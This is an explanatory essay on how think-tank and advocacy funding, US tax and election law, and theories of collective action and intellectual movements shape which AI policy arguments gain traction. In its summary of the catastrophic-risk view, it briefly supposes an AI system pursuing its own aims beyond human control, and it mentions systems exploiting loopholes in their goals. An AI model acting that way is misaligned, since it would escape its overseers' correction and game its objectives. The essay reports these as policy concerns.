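# How think-tank funding and advocacy shape which arguments about AI policy gain currency

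## What are think tanks and advocacy groups, and which AI arguments do they promote?

A think tank produces policy research and promotes it to officials, journalists and the public. An advocacy group mainly presses for a policy, whether or not it does research. In the United States, most think tanks and advocacy groups are nonprofits funded by foundations, companies, governments and individual donors. Many now work on artificial intelligence, and they disagree about whether AI needs new rules, which rules, and how soon. Their funders have their own interests and convictions, which may affect which arguments officials hear.

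Scholars have tried to define think tanks more narrowly. Weaver and McGann's 2000 definition, quoted in *Think tanks*, limits the term to nonprofit research organisations with "substantial organisational autonomy" from government, firms, interest groups and parties. *What's a Think Tank?*, a Furman University library guide, describes American think tanks as organisationally, but not always financially, independent of government and universities. An institute can therefore depend on a donor for its rent and still meet the definition. The guide adds that the line between think tanks and advocacy organisations is often so ambiguous that nobody can say with certainty how many think tanks the United States has.

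The Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute in Washington, shows how hard it is to separate research from advocacy. It employs analysts and publishes their studies, and the sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, credits it with conceiving the 2006 Massachusetts health law that became a model for President Obama's reform. Jim DeMint also gave up a seat in the US Senate to lead it, which suggests that its role goes beyond research. On the Democratic side, the Progressive Policy Institute helped create Bill Clinton's "new Democrat" agenda and paid for his travels around the country as he rose to national prominence. Even the Brookings Institution, which has a more scholarly reputation, issued briefs and held events on welfare and marriage, as Heritage did, in the months before Congress was due to renew the welfare law in 2002.

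### From research institutes to the "war of ideas"

The oldest American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dates from 1910. Robert Brookings founded the Institute for Government Research, the first part of what became the Brookings Institution, in 1916. According to Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, reformers of that period hoped that trained social scientists would push aside patronage politics and find real solutions to the problems of an industrial economy. The early institutes mostly kept a low profile. Brookings scholars joked that they wrote their books for policymakers but college students read them. But in the 1930s Brookings scholars led an effort against Franklin Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration, which they thought was slowing the recovery. After the Second World War, government became a major customer.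 RAND began in 1946 as an offshoot of the Douglas Aircraft company, became an independent corporation in 1948, and did military planning research under government contract.

Institutes that openly took a side, such as Heritage, appeared in the 1970s. Rich counts fewer than 70 think tanks in 1970 and more than 300 by the turn of the century, and finds that many of their experts "behave like advocates", starting from a position and marketing it hard. Competition also changed what think tanks produced. According to Medvetz, as reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Received wisdom*, they came to rely on public attention and so turned to quick, readable reports that suit journalists' needs. But Medvetz does not think that closeness to politicians is new or that conservatives invented it, and the Clinton case supports him.

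### What the law lets them spend, and whose names it reveals

Many think tanks are charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations after a section of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, a charity may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate, and lobbying (attempting to influence legislation) may be "no substantial part" of what it does. The statute doesn't define that phrase. *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Chung, 2026), a report for Congress, notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5 and 20 percent of an organisation's spending.

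A charity that dislikes the vagueness can choose a numerical limit instead. *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, gives the limit as 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, falling in steps to 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, with a cap of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million could spend up to $400,000 on lobbying. Brookings spent $105.2 million in 2025, and a charity of that size would reach the $1 million cap at less than one percent of its budget.

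These limits are looser than they sound because the law defines lobbying narrowly. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that nonpartisan research may fall outside the definition, as may discussion of broad social issues that avoids specific legislation. Testimony that a legislature officially requests generally does not count, nor does contacting executive agencies about matters other than legislation. These activities make up much of a think tank's work. A charity could spend nearly all its money studying AI risk, or what AI rules would cost, and brief agencies on its findings without using any of its lobbying allowance. But an article that appeals to the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

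A social-welfare group, or 501(c)(4) organisation, may lobby as its "sole or primary activity", in the IRS's words, and may do some campaign work so long as that is not its main activity. Trade associations, which represent companies, may do the same. Gifts to a social-welfare group are generally not deductible, so organisers who want both deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby commonly set up a charity for the research and a social-welfare group for the lobbying. Chung warns that the charity risks its status if its resources pay for campaign activity.

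Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They emerged from two court rulings in 2010. According to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, they can take money from individuals, companies and unions, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. They may not give to candidates or coordinate their advertising with them. The courts reasoned that spending without coordination does not create a risk of bought favours, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) summarises. But Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a hostile account of recent FEC decisions, describes one that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing.

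Disclosure follows a different pattern from spending. In the table, "private foundation" means a charity that typically gets its money from one or a few donors and makes grants to other organisations.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Limited | Forbidden | No; the IRS receives the names of large donors but withholds them |
| Private foundation | Taxed from the first dollar | Forbidden | Yes |
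| Social-welfare group | Unlimited | Allowed if not the main activity | Generally no; since 2020 the annual return to the IRS omits them too |
| Super PAC | Spends only on elections | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | Yes |

The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms the general rule and the exception for private foundations. Despite the "yes" for super PACs, the original source of a donation can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If a social-welfare group gives to a super PAC, the public report may name only the group.

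### Four arguments about AI

**Catastrophic risk.** Companies are racing to build AI systems that could outperform people at most intellectual work, but they cannot fully explain or predict how these systems behave. A capable enough system might help someone make a pandemic weapon, or might pursue its own aims in ways that people could not reverse. Mass death and a permanent loss of human control cannot be undone, so a government that waits for proof will act too late. Developers of the most powerful models should have to test them and report dangers, and some people who hold this view would forbid a model's release until its developer can show that it is safe.

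**Present harms.** Some groups argue that AI is already hurting people. Employers, landlords and public agencies use software to decide who gets a job, a flat or a benefit, and its mistakes fall hardest on those least able to contest them. Police use AI for surveillance, workers lose their jobs to it, and a few corporations own the technology. These groups say that the victims can be named and that governments could often enact remedies this year. Many add that talk of extinction draws attention away from those victims and flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

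Groups that favor light regulation argue that AI promises better medicine, cheaper services and faster growth, and that delay harms people too, though less visibly. They say existing law already covers fraud, discrimination and defective products. In their view, rules for hypothetical dangers would burden start-ups most, since large firms can afford compliance departments, and would invite regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. They think fifty different sets of state rules would be even worse, so they support preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

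**Competition with China.** Whichever country leads in AI will have the stronger economy and military and will write the standards that others adopt. If the United States slowed down, China would not, and the world would get the same technology on an authoritarian government's terms.

The argument from competition with China differs from the others because it does not settle what to do about AI at home. Opponents of new rules use it to argue that the rules would put the country at a disadvantage. Others use it to support restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, or stricter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of their models. Many people believe several of the four arguments at once. The arguments compete most directly for the time of legislators and their staff, who can hold only so many hearings.

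### What it means for an argument to gain currency

The currency of an argument is how often officials, journalists and legislators repeat, cite or act on it, whether or not it is sound. Researchers have several ways to measure this, but each captures only part of it.

Citations are the easiest sign of a think tank's influence to count. In congressional records from 1993 to 2002, conservative politicians cited Brookings almost as often as liberal ones did, which is decent evidence that its name was respected in both parties. But this doesn't show that its arguments changed anyone's mind, since legislators may look for a supporting study after deciding how to vote. Counts of congressional testimony can also mislead, because committees choose their own witnesses and a friendly chair can make a marginal view look central. These counts also leave out private briefings.

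Rich reports that in the first four months of 2002 the *Washington Post* referred to four think tanks twelve times in connection with welfare reform, and only twice to four universities with well-known welfare scholars. Rich rightly calls this a crude indication. The numbers are small, and a newspaper may mention an argument to dismiss it.

Bill text is closer to government action, and a researcher can compare it with an organisation's earlier drafts. But the wording rarely reveals where an idea came from. Obama's health law, for example, does not mention Heritage. Bill text also leaves out any bill that a campaign stopped from being written, which is a serious gap when one side wants few new rules. Polls show what the public will agree to when asked, though the answers shift with the wording of the question. They are weak evidence of how much anybody cares.

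An argument can also take years to influence policy. Charles Murray's book *Losing Ground*, which the Manhattan Institute funded and promoted, appeared in 1984, and Medvetz names it as an influence on the welfare reform of 1996. A study that followed the book for only a year or two would have missed this. No measure of an argument's currency can by itself show that money was the cause, because that requires some idea of how the argument would have fared without the funding.

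Think tanks and advocacy groups sometimes aim to set the agenda, which means influencing which problems and solutions people discuss rather than which side wins. During the welfare debate of 2001 and 2002, four think tanks with different politics all published work on marriage rates. They disagreed, but together they helped keep marriage among the topics considered for welfare law. In AI policy, a hearing on whether models could help terrorists is a small victory for people who argue that AI poses catastrophic risks, even if every witness says no, because the committee could have spent that time on hiring software.

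Money can make an argument more prominent without changing anyone's mind. Donors tend to pay people who already agree with them, and this selection effect draws more attention to views that were already sincerely held. *Losing Ground* would be an example if Murray would have argued the same thing unpaid. In that case, the institute's money would have given him time to write and an audience without changing his opinion.

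A steering effect is a change that a grant causes in what its recipient studies, says or leaves unsaid. Medvetz reports that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many think-tank experts dropped their earlier topics and began to propose "terrorism studies". He presents this as a way of fitting their work to what funders wanted. That is plausible, but the attacks also gave anyone in the field a good reason to change subject. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what these experts had planned to write before the attacks, and whether the interests of comparable scholars with no funder to please also shifted.

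## What does it cost to make a policy idea known?

Most of the money donors give think tanks pays for staff. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is usually sceptical of technology regulation, spent $6.8 million in the year to February 2024. About 64 percent of that was pay, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Information Technology And Innovation Foundation*. GovAI, a London research group on AI governance, spent $11.9 million in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts staff costs at about 60 percent.

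### From research to repetition

One example is the proposal that outside auditors should check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. GovAI published a paper on such reviews in 2025, with at least six of its researchers as co-authors. At the research stage, a funder pays for months of salary and sometimes for a survey or a data set. Turning the research into a report that a busy official will open then takes editors and designers. GovAI hired a senior research editor in January 2026.

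A bill requiring audits has to specify who counts as an auditor, what companies must hand over and what happens if they refuse, whereas a paper can recommend audits without settling those details. Drafting the bill takes a lawyer who knows how Congress writes statutes. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to make audits mandatory, wrote its own model legislation. A charity that presses for a specific bill also begins to use up its lobbying allowance.

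Briefing officials requires someone who lives near them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave hundreds of briefings in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Some groups also pay for travel. The House Committee on Ethics approved a congressional aide's ITIF-sponsored trip to Boston in September 2025.

Congress pays witnesses no fee for testimony, so their employers pay for the days of preparation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes 14 appearances before Congress and 18 Capitol Hill briefings in 2025 to extra spending on its government-affairs team. Thierer (2025), who works for the free-market R Street Institute, warned a House committee in his testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, that legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. R Street's *Impact Report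 2025* (2025) describes testimony as one part of a scholar's job, along with press commentary, events and private meetings. Press work usually needs specialists too, and ITIF paid its managing editor $290,000.

The group then has to do much of this again in every new Congress, because members retire and their aides move on, which makes fundraising a permanent expense. In *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), warned that closing it would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. Green-Lowe was asking for money, but the warning is plausible, since an aide who has lost one contact has less reason to spend time on the next. CAIP did lay off most of its staff, and later estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or a minimum of about $900,000.

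### A worked budget

Think tanks rarely publish the price of a report, but their accounts allow an estimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which studies defence, foreign policy and AI, spent $13.8 million in the year to September 2024, according to ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*. It published 32 reports in 2025, by its own count (CNAS, 2025). That comes to $431,000 a report, but CNAS also spends money on other work, such as the 40 events it held in 2025. If half the money went on reports, which is a guess, and spending was the same in both periods, each report cost about $216,000.

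Estimating the cost from salaries gives a similar figure. CNAS paid its programme directors between $212,000 and $268,000. The estimate is based on a director on $240,000 working on a report for three months and a junior researcher on $80,000 working on it for six, with benefits and payroll taxes adding 20 percent to their pay and editing and design costing $15,000. A useful benchmark for overhead is Resources for the Future, an environmental think tank whose *2025 Annual Report* gives management, administration and fundraising as 25 percent of its spending.

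The cost of placing someone in a legislator's office for a year is easier to estimate. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays experts in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics object to the programme's funders. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists a salary of $113,000 a year, $15,000 towards health care, $3,000 for training and up to $3,000 for moving. We assume the fellow collects all of it, the legislator's office pays nothing, and overhead is again 25 percent.

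| | One think-tank report | One year in a legislator's office |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100,000 | $113,000 |
| Benefits, training and moving | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Editing and design | $15,000 | None |
| Overhead | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Estimated total | $180,000 | $179,000 |

The near-match is a coincidence that depends on the assumptions. Horizon's accounts provide a check on the second column. Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which copies tax data. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a cohort of 27 but doesn't give the year. If the 2024 cohort was that size and all the money went to fellows, Horizon spent $194,000 on each. The true figure is probably lower, because Horizon also runs workshops and a careers website.

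The cost per product depends heavily on what an organization counts as a product. GovAI's spending comes to $425,000 for each of the 28 publications it lists for 2025, but the money also supported about 80 fellows, and many papers had outside co-authors whom somebody else paid. R Street Institute's *By the Numbers 2024* (2025) reports a budget of more than $14 million and over 700 products. The average is only about $20,000 per product because the count includes opinion articles.

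About $200,000 is still a reasonable guess for a substantial report, or for a year of an expert's help to one office. A sustained effort costs several times more. The CNAS programme on technology and national security cost $1.8 million in the year to September 2024, according to Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. CAIP's $150,000 a month also comes to $1.8 million a year.

### Who has a reason to pay

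Two groups with the same amount at stake may raise very different sums. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A new AI rule might, for example, cost five firms $100 million each and bring 100 million people benefits of $5 each, for a total of $500 million on each side. A firm that could raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points would gain $10 million on average, so it could spend $5 million on lobbying and research and still come out ahead. A citizen would have little reason to give up an afternoon for $5, even if doing so guaranteed the rule's adoption.

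More generally, if *n* members of a group would share a benefit *V* equally, one of them has a financial reason to act alone only when

*p* × *V*/*n* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of acting and *p* is how much the action raises the chance of success. *V* is $500 million for both groups, but *n* is 5 for the firms and 100 million for the public. If everyone in the larger group gave ten cents, they would have $10 million to spend. But each person does better by keeping the ten cents and letting the others pay. The firms face the same temptation, since a firm that contributes nothing still benefits if the rule fails. With only five of them, though, each can see who has not paid, and one firm may find it worthwhile to cover the whole bill.

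Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they did so mainly by offering members something extra, such as insurance or a professional journal, or by compelling them to join. Philanthropy avoids the difficulty of organising, because one rich donor with a strong conviction can pay for work that 100 million people would not. But the donor then decides which of the public's concerns get a research staff.

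Olson's arithmetic also needs some adjustment for AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe has far more than $5 at stake, but one person's letter still barely changes the outcome, so people are still tempted to leave the work to others. Companies don't all have the same interest either, since a rule that requires audits costs AI developers money and brings auditors income.

### Free help for busy offices

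A group that has paid for a report usually gives it away. In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), the communications scholar Oscar Gandy called this an information subsidy. Officials and journalists need information but have little time or money to produce it, so a source can get them to use more of its information by lowering the price. An aide can read a report that cost $180,000 to produce in an hour. If nobody has written an equivalent report for the other side, the aide's office would have to pay as much to commission one. The free report has an advantage even if the aide is honest and the two arguments are equally good. Gandy also thought a subsidy worked better when its user did not notice the source's interest, as when a company's figures reach an official through a newspaper story.

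Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff applied a similar idea to Congress in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). They asked why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbyists are trying to buy votes or change minds. They argued that legislators care about more issues than their offices have time to work on. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote lets a friendly legislator do more on the lobbyist's issue.

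Suppose a legislator's office has 40 staff hours a week for AI and housing, and spends 10 of them on AI. An outside group then supplies 40 hours of help a week that the office can use only on AI, which raises the total for AI to 50. Even if the office moves all its own time to housing, AI still gets 40 hours, four times as much as before. The legislator's opinion hasn't changed, but the office may now have time to write an AI bill.

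A fellow whose salary comes from an outside funder is similar to this example. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends one such fellowship programme to donors, notes that less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Help is most valuable to an office without its own expert. The comparison is imperfect because a fellow works for the legislator, while a lobbyist can withhold help from any bill the client dislikes. But the funder still chose to put the extra hours into AI rather than another issue, such as housing.

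Hall and Deardorff's model describes a selection effect, in which the subsidy increases the effort of legislators who were already persuaded. The model probably fits AI less well than it fits taxes or guns, on which most legislators had made up their minds long before a lobbyist contacted them. Many had no settled view of advanced AI when it first came before them, and an early briefing could have helped them form one.

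### Waiting for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why some proposals suddenly get serious attention after years of neglect. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional aides and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

- **Problems.** A disaster or a worrying statistic persuades officials that they ought to do something about a condition they had previously tolerated.
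- **Policies.** Specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years, and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive.
- **Politics.** Elections, new appointments and changes in the public mood make officials more or less willing to act.

A proposal has its best chance when somebody can connect it to a recognized problem and favorable political conditions. Kingdon called such an opening a policy window and found that it rarely lasts long.

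Officials in a hurry choose among existing proposals, so a group that can keep one ready for years has an advantage over a group with a better idea and six months of funding. Suppose the chance of an opening for mandatory audits is 10 percent in any year. A group with ten years of funding has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one opening before its money runs out. The chance is 41 percent with five years of funding and about 5 percent with six months, which CAIP set as its minimum.

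Reserves therefore matter as well as income. In September 2024, CNAS had net assets equal to about 21 months of its spending, and Horizon ended that year with enough for nearly four years, assuming both were free to spend the money. CAIP had only a small reserve. *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks*, a Center for Global Development post, reports that many foundations are moving from unrestricted support to smaller grants for particular projects. The post is mainly about development institutes, but the problem is general. A project grant may pay for a report without paying anyone to keep it up to date until officials want it.

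CSET's work on computer chips may be an example of good timing. According to its *Annual Report* (2026), CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips a year before pandemic shortages made semiconductors front-page news. This is weak evidence of influence, since CSET has no reason to fill its annual report with papers that never became timely. Kingdon's account has a related weakness, because a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than before.

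### When cheap ideas spread

Some ideas become known quickly with little money. ControlAI, a campaign group, got 60 meetings by sending unsolicited messages to members of both houses of the British Parliament, and 20 of the legislators signed a statement that treated extinction from AI as a serious risk. The forum post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* relays this account from an interview with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. The campaign needed staff time but no existing political network. One signature for every three meetings is less impressive than it sounds, because legislators who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the message, and signing a statement commits them to very little.

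Ideas seem to need little money to spread when people can grasp them in a sentence and already feel the problem, as residents do when they oppose a data centre near their homes. A standard for AI auditors has neither advantage, so supporters have to explain it to one office at a time. Paying for those explanations doesn't guarantee success. By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held over 400 congressional meetings, but Congress did not pass its legislation.

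### When text costs almost nothing

AI reduces the cost of some of this work much more than the rest. The Center for Global Development post says language models can make a "passable attempt" at a policy brief, which understates what current models can do. It suggests producing 50 versions of a brief for 50 audiences. If AI did the junior researcher's work, the editing and the design on a $180,000 report for free, the senior author and the overhead would still cost $117,000, so the saving would be about a third. A year's placement would cost the same if the office still wanted a person it could question and trust.

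Legislators would have no more time to read, so if ten times as many competent briefs arrived, an aide might read the same number and choose the ones from people they already know. The Center for Global Development post predicts that trust, original data and political judgement will become more important as text gets cheaper to produce. The prediction is plausible, though it comes from a think tank and presents think tanks favourably. Such a change would favour groups that have already spent years paying for offices and contacts in Washington.

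AI could also weaken those groups. An aide with a good model can ask it for the other side's case, check a report's calculations or draft a bill without calling a lobbyist. Gandy's subsidy would then be worth less to the office, which could produce much of the information itself. Outside groups would still have private knowledge to offer, such as which colleagues might vote for the bill and what they would want in return.

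## How do sociologists and critics explain the influence of think tanks?

Money can keep a report in circulation and its author in Washington, but other people still have to repeat the idea for it to spread. In his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, the economist Friedrich Hayek called these people "secondhand dealers in ideas". He included journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors who speak outside their own fields. He argued that they need not understand any subject well, and that their power comes from choosing which experts the public hears about. Hayek complained that most economists had probably always opposed socialism and tariffs, while the public heard from the minority who favoured them.

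Hayek doubted that owners could control these intermediaries. An employer hires an editor or a lecturer for knowledge the employer lacks, so the employee makes most daily decisions according to their own convictions. According to Hayek, capitalist-owned newspapers and universities under "reactionary" governors had moved opinion towards socialism because their staff believed in it. If he was right, donors will often fail to steer an institution directly and would do better to choose staff who already share their views.

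He also thought that intermediaries liked large ideas. They judged a proposal by how well it fitted their general picture of the world, and socialists offered them a whole new society. Defenders of free markets offered small improvements, because they had to seem practical to keep the attention of businessmen and officials. Hayek wanted them to have the courage to be "Utopian" and leave the compromises to politicians.

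Antony Fisher, a British businessman, heard the gist of this argument from Hayek in 1945, four years before the essay appeared. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Fisher, Antony (1915–1988)*, he told Hayek that he planned to enter politics, and Hayek challenged him to change the long-term climate of opinion instead. Hayek later recalled "considerable trouble persuading him that mass propaganda was futile", as quoted in DeSmog's critical account, *The 'Second Hand Dealers in Ideas' Who Sold Us Neoliberalism* (2014). Fisher had no money readily available at first. The Online Library of Liberty (2013) relates that he and two friends set up the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London as a charity in 1955, and Fisher's own company sold in the 1960s for £21 million. The institute wrote for teachers, academics and journalists about markets. Fisher later helped start or advised institutes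 in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States, including the Manhattan Institute, which later backed *Losing Ground*.

A book of essays from the IEA (2016) carries a line from Margaret Thatcher on its dedication page: "They were the few, but they were right, and they saved Britain." That is good evidence that she valued the institute, but weaker evidence that it changed policy, because she took office in 1979 after years of high inflation and strikes had discredited the old policies without any help from a think tank. *Waging the War of Ideas* (Moore, 2025) notes that the IEA has since become an important subject for historians of neoliberalism in Britain, though historians have less reason to write about an institute whose side lost.

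Hayek also overstated his case. He wrote that once the more active intellectuals adopt a set of beliefs, its general acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible", and he suggested that American intellectuals already supported economic planning. The United States did not adopt a planned economy. A follower of Hayek could answer that institutes like Fisher's prevented it, but that defense would make the theory hard to disprove.

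### Room for only a few positions

The sociologist Randall Collins traced chains of teachers and pupils among philosophers for *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). He found that in any period that produces new ideas, between three and six networks link the leading figures of one generation to the next. With only one network, there is nobody to argue against and thought stagnates. When more than six flourish at once, some fail to recruit followers and die out in the next generation. Collins calls this the "law of small numbers", and in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2020) he describes the surplus positions as distractions in a limited "attention space".

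If Collins is right that attention is limited, a selection effect can do harm even when every grant goes to somebody sincere, because funding one view makes it harder for another to keep its place. If attention can grow, the same grant takes nothing from the other side. Much of the quarrel between people who worry about catastrophic AI and people who worry about present harms depends on whether attention is limited.

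Collins's law doesn't settle the question. He counted schools of philosophy over generations, but Congress has argued about advanced AI for only a few years and can make room for more AI hearings by holding fewer on something else. The four arguments about AI described earlier would also fit within Collins's limit of six. Fuller, a critic of the book, objects that his method is a "mere mirror" that reflects the standing of philosophy's winners. This is a serious fault for a question about money, because a study that starts from the survivors cannot easily show whether they had better arguments or richer backers.

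### Conditions for a successful movement

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), the American sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross ask why some intellectual movements gain followers, prestige and institutional stability. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that new ideas are necessary but win because their champions build networks and alliances. He said people are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

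Luke Muehlhauser, the interviewer, was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the dangers of superhuman AI. So at least one leader in AI safety was asking sociologists how movements succeed while most computer scientists still ignored those dangers. This makes the field an interesting test of the theory, but not an entirely independent one.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Members who meet through these activities take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas keep reaching the wider debate.

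**High-status complaints.** A movement is more likely to emerge when prominent intellectuals object to the main tendencies of their field. This condition fits AI safety rather badly, though it explains how the movement became respectable better than how it began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI around the year 2000, had dropped out of high school. An interviewee in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) described the main advocates as "self-taught". The movement gained academic standing from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published on the subject in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016. In the early 2020s, most academics still thought the subject "very fringe", a professor says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

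Movements do better when they can get money, jobs, prestige and places to publish. AI safety eventually had all of these, but its argument persuaded a donor before the donor's money helped promote it. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he came to lead, changed its position in 2015, after the argument had circulated for more than a decade. Taillandier and colleagues report that Karnofsky credited the change to an open letter on AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

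In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a large sum into the field through a foundation that closed within the year, when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, which shows that it didn't depend on one donor. But other donors kept funding it, so its survival doesn't show that it could manage without any.

Frickel and Gross argue that sustained contact with potential members helps a movement recruit, in places such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. AI safety fits this account well, although it built many of these places itself. Open Philanthropy helped support dozens of student clubs in a single year, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme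 that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of that rise must come from the public's sudden interest in AI.

Participants have to frame their ideas in terms of what people in the field already care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, turned a philosophical worry about extinction into five engineering problems, such as systems that find loopholes in their goals or fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with defining a technical research agenda. But the 2016 paper's success was partial. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found many unfamiliar with core safety concepts. Legislators had already held hearings on the subject by then, so an argument can apparently gain currency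 in politics before it has persuaded its own discipline.

The theory does fairly well, perhaps because it is hard to contradict. Each condition only makes success more likely, and nobody would expect a movement to benefit from having less money and fewer recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the theory, objects that it lists favourable conditions but contains very little on the concrete mechanisms behind them. Comparison with another movement would help, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in any depth the researchers who study present harms, though these researchers have their own conferences, university posts and donors. It is also unclear how much influence there is to explain. Ahmed and colleagues write that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the AI safety community for solutions, while Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety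 Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* takes a more sceptical view in its title.

### Complaints about the industry

Medvetz argues in *Think Tanks in America* (2012) that a think tank gets its standing from other institutions. It takes credentials from universities, access from politics, money and salesmanship from business, and visibility from the press. Each of these helps it get the others, since a doctorate makes an analyst more quotable and press quotations impress donors. A think tank has to keep balancing them because it would lose its political allies if it became purely academic and its claim to expertise if it became purely a lobby.

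Medvetz complains that this pushes independent scholars aside. Officials and journalists who can get a short, usable study from a think tank have less need of a professor who answers to no client. Hayek had suspected something similar, writing that a scholar who takes charge of an institute soon stops being a scholar and starts judging issues by fashionable general ideas. He made no exception for institutes on his own side.

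Rich's count of *Washington Post* references to think tanks and universities fits Medvetz's claim, but it would look the same if professors had never wanted to be public experts. In AI, some plainly didn't want to be. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic after a meeting with AI safety groups, explains that computer scientists became wary of speculating about the future because earlier overpromising had damaged their field's reputation. Think tanks and nonprofits could then take up a subject that most academics had avoided. Professors who did want to discuss it, such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, became some of its best-known voices. Medvetz may therefore be mostly wrong about catastrophic AI risk, even if he is right about welfare policy, where universities had plenty of willing experts.

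The political scientist Daniel Drezner puts more of the blame on patrons. *The Ideas Industry* (2017) contrasts public intellectuals, who know enough to criticise many ideas, with "thought leaders", who confidently promote one big idea. Drezner argues that falling trust in authority, political polarisation and the growing wealth of the very rich have all favoured thought leaders. People who got rich by backing a bold idea tend to like others who have one, and few of them like to fund criticism. Drezner thinks thought leaders are useful for introducing new ideas, but that critics are needed to identify the bad ones.

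Examples from both sides of the AI debate support this. Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based", accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Taillandier and colleagues found that it relied heavily on intuition in judging AI risk. On the corporate side, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for those about its downsides.

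But patrons sometimes pay for critics. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the article just quoted is a long criticism of the field that Coefficient Giving supports. It warns of groupthink and reports a complaint that grant-makers helped make one line of research fashionable. This is only one article, and it objects more to how the field works than to its central worry, but Drezner's account would not predict it. It is also unclear whether patrons created the demand for big ideas. In 1949, Hayek thought intellectuals preferred sweeping visions, even though many of them worked for people who hated those visions. Donors may be paying for what audiences already like.

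The journalist William Greider was more concerned with timing. In *Who Will Tell the People* (1992), he used the term "deep lobbying" for efforts to shape a subject several years before the public starts to debate it. He considered this legitimate, but he worried that whoever defines a problem has often settled what the solution will look like, and that by the time voters notice, they can only choose among the options that remain.

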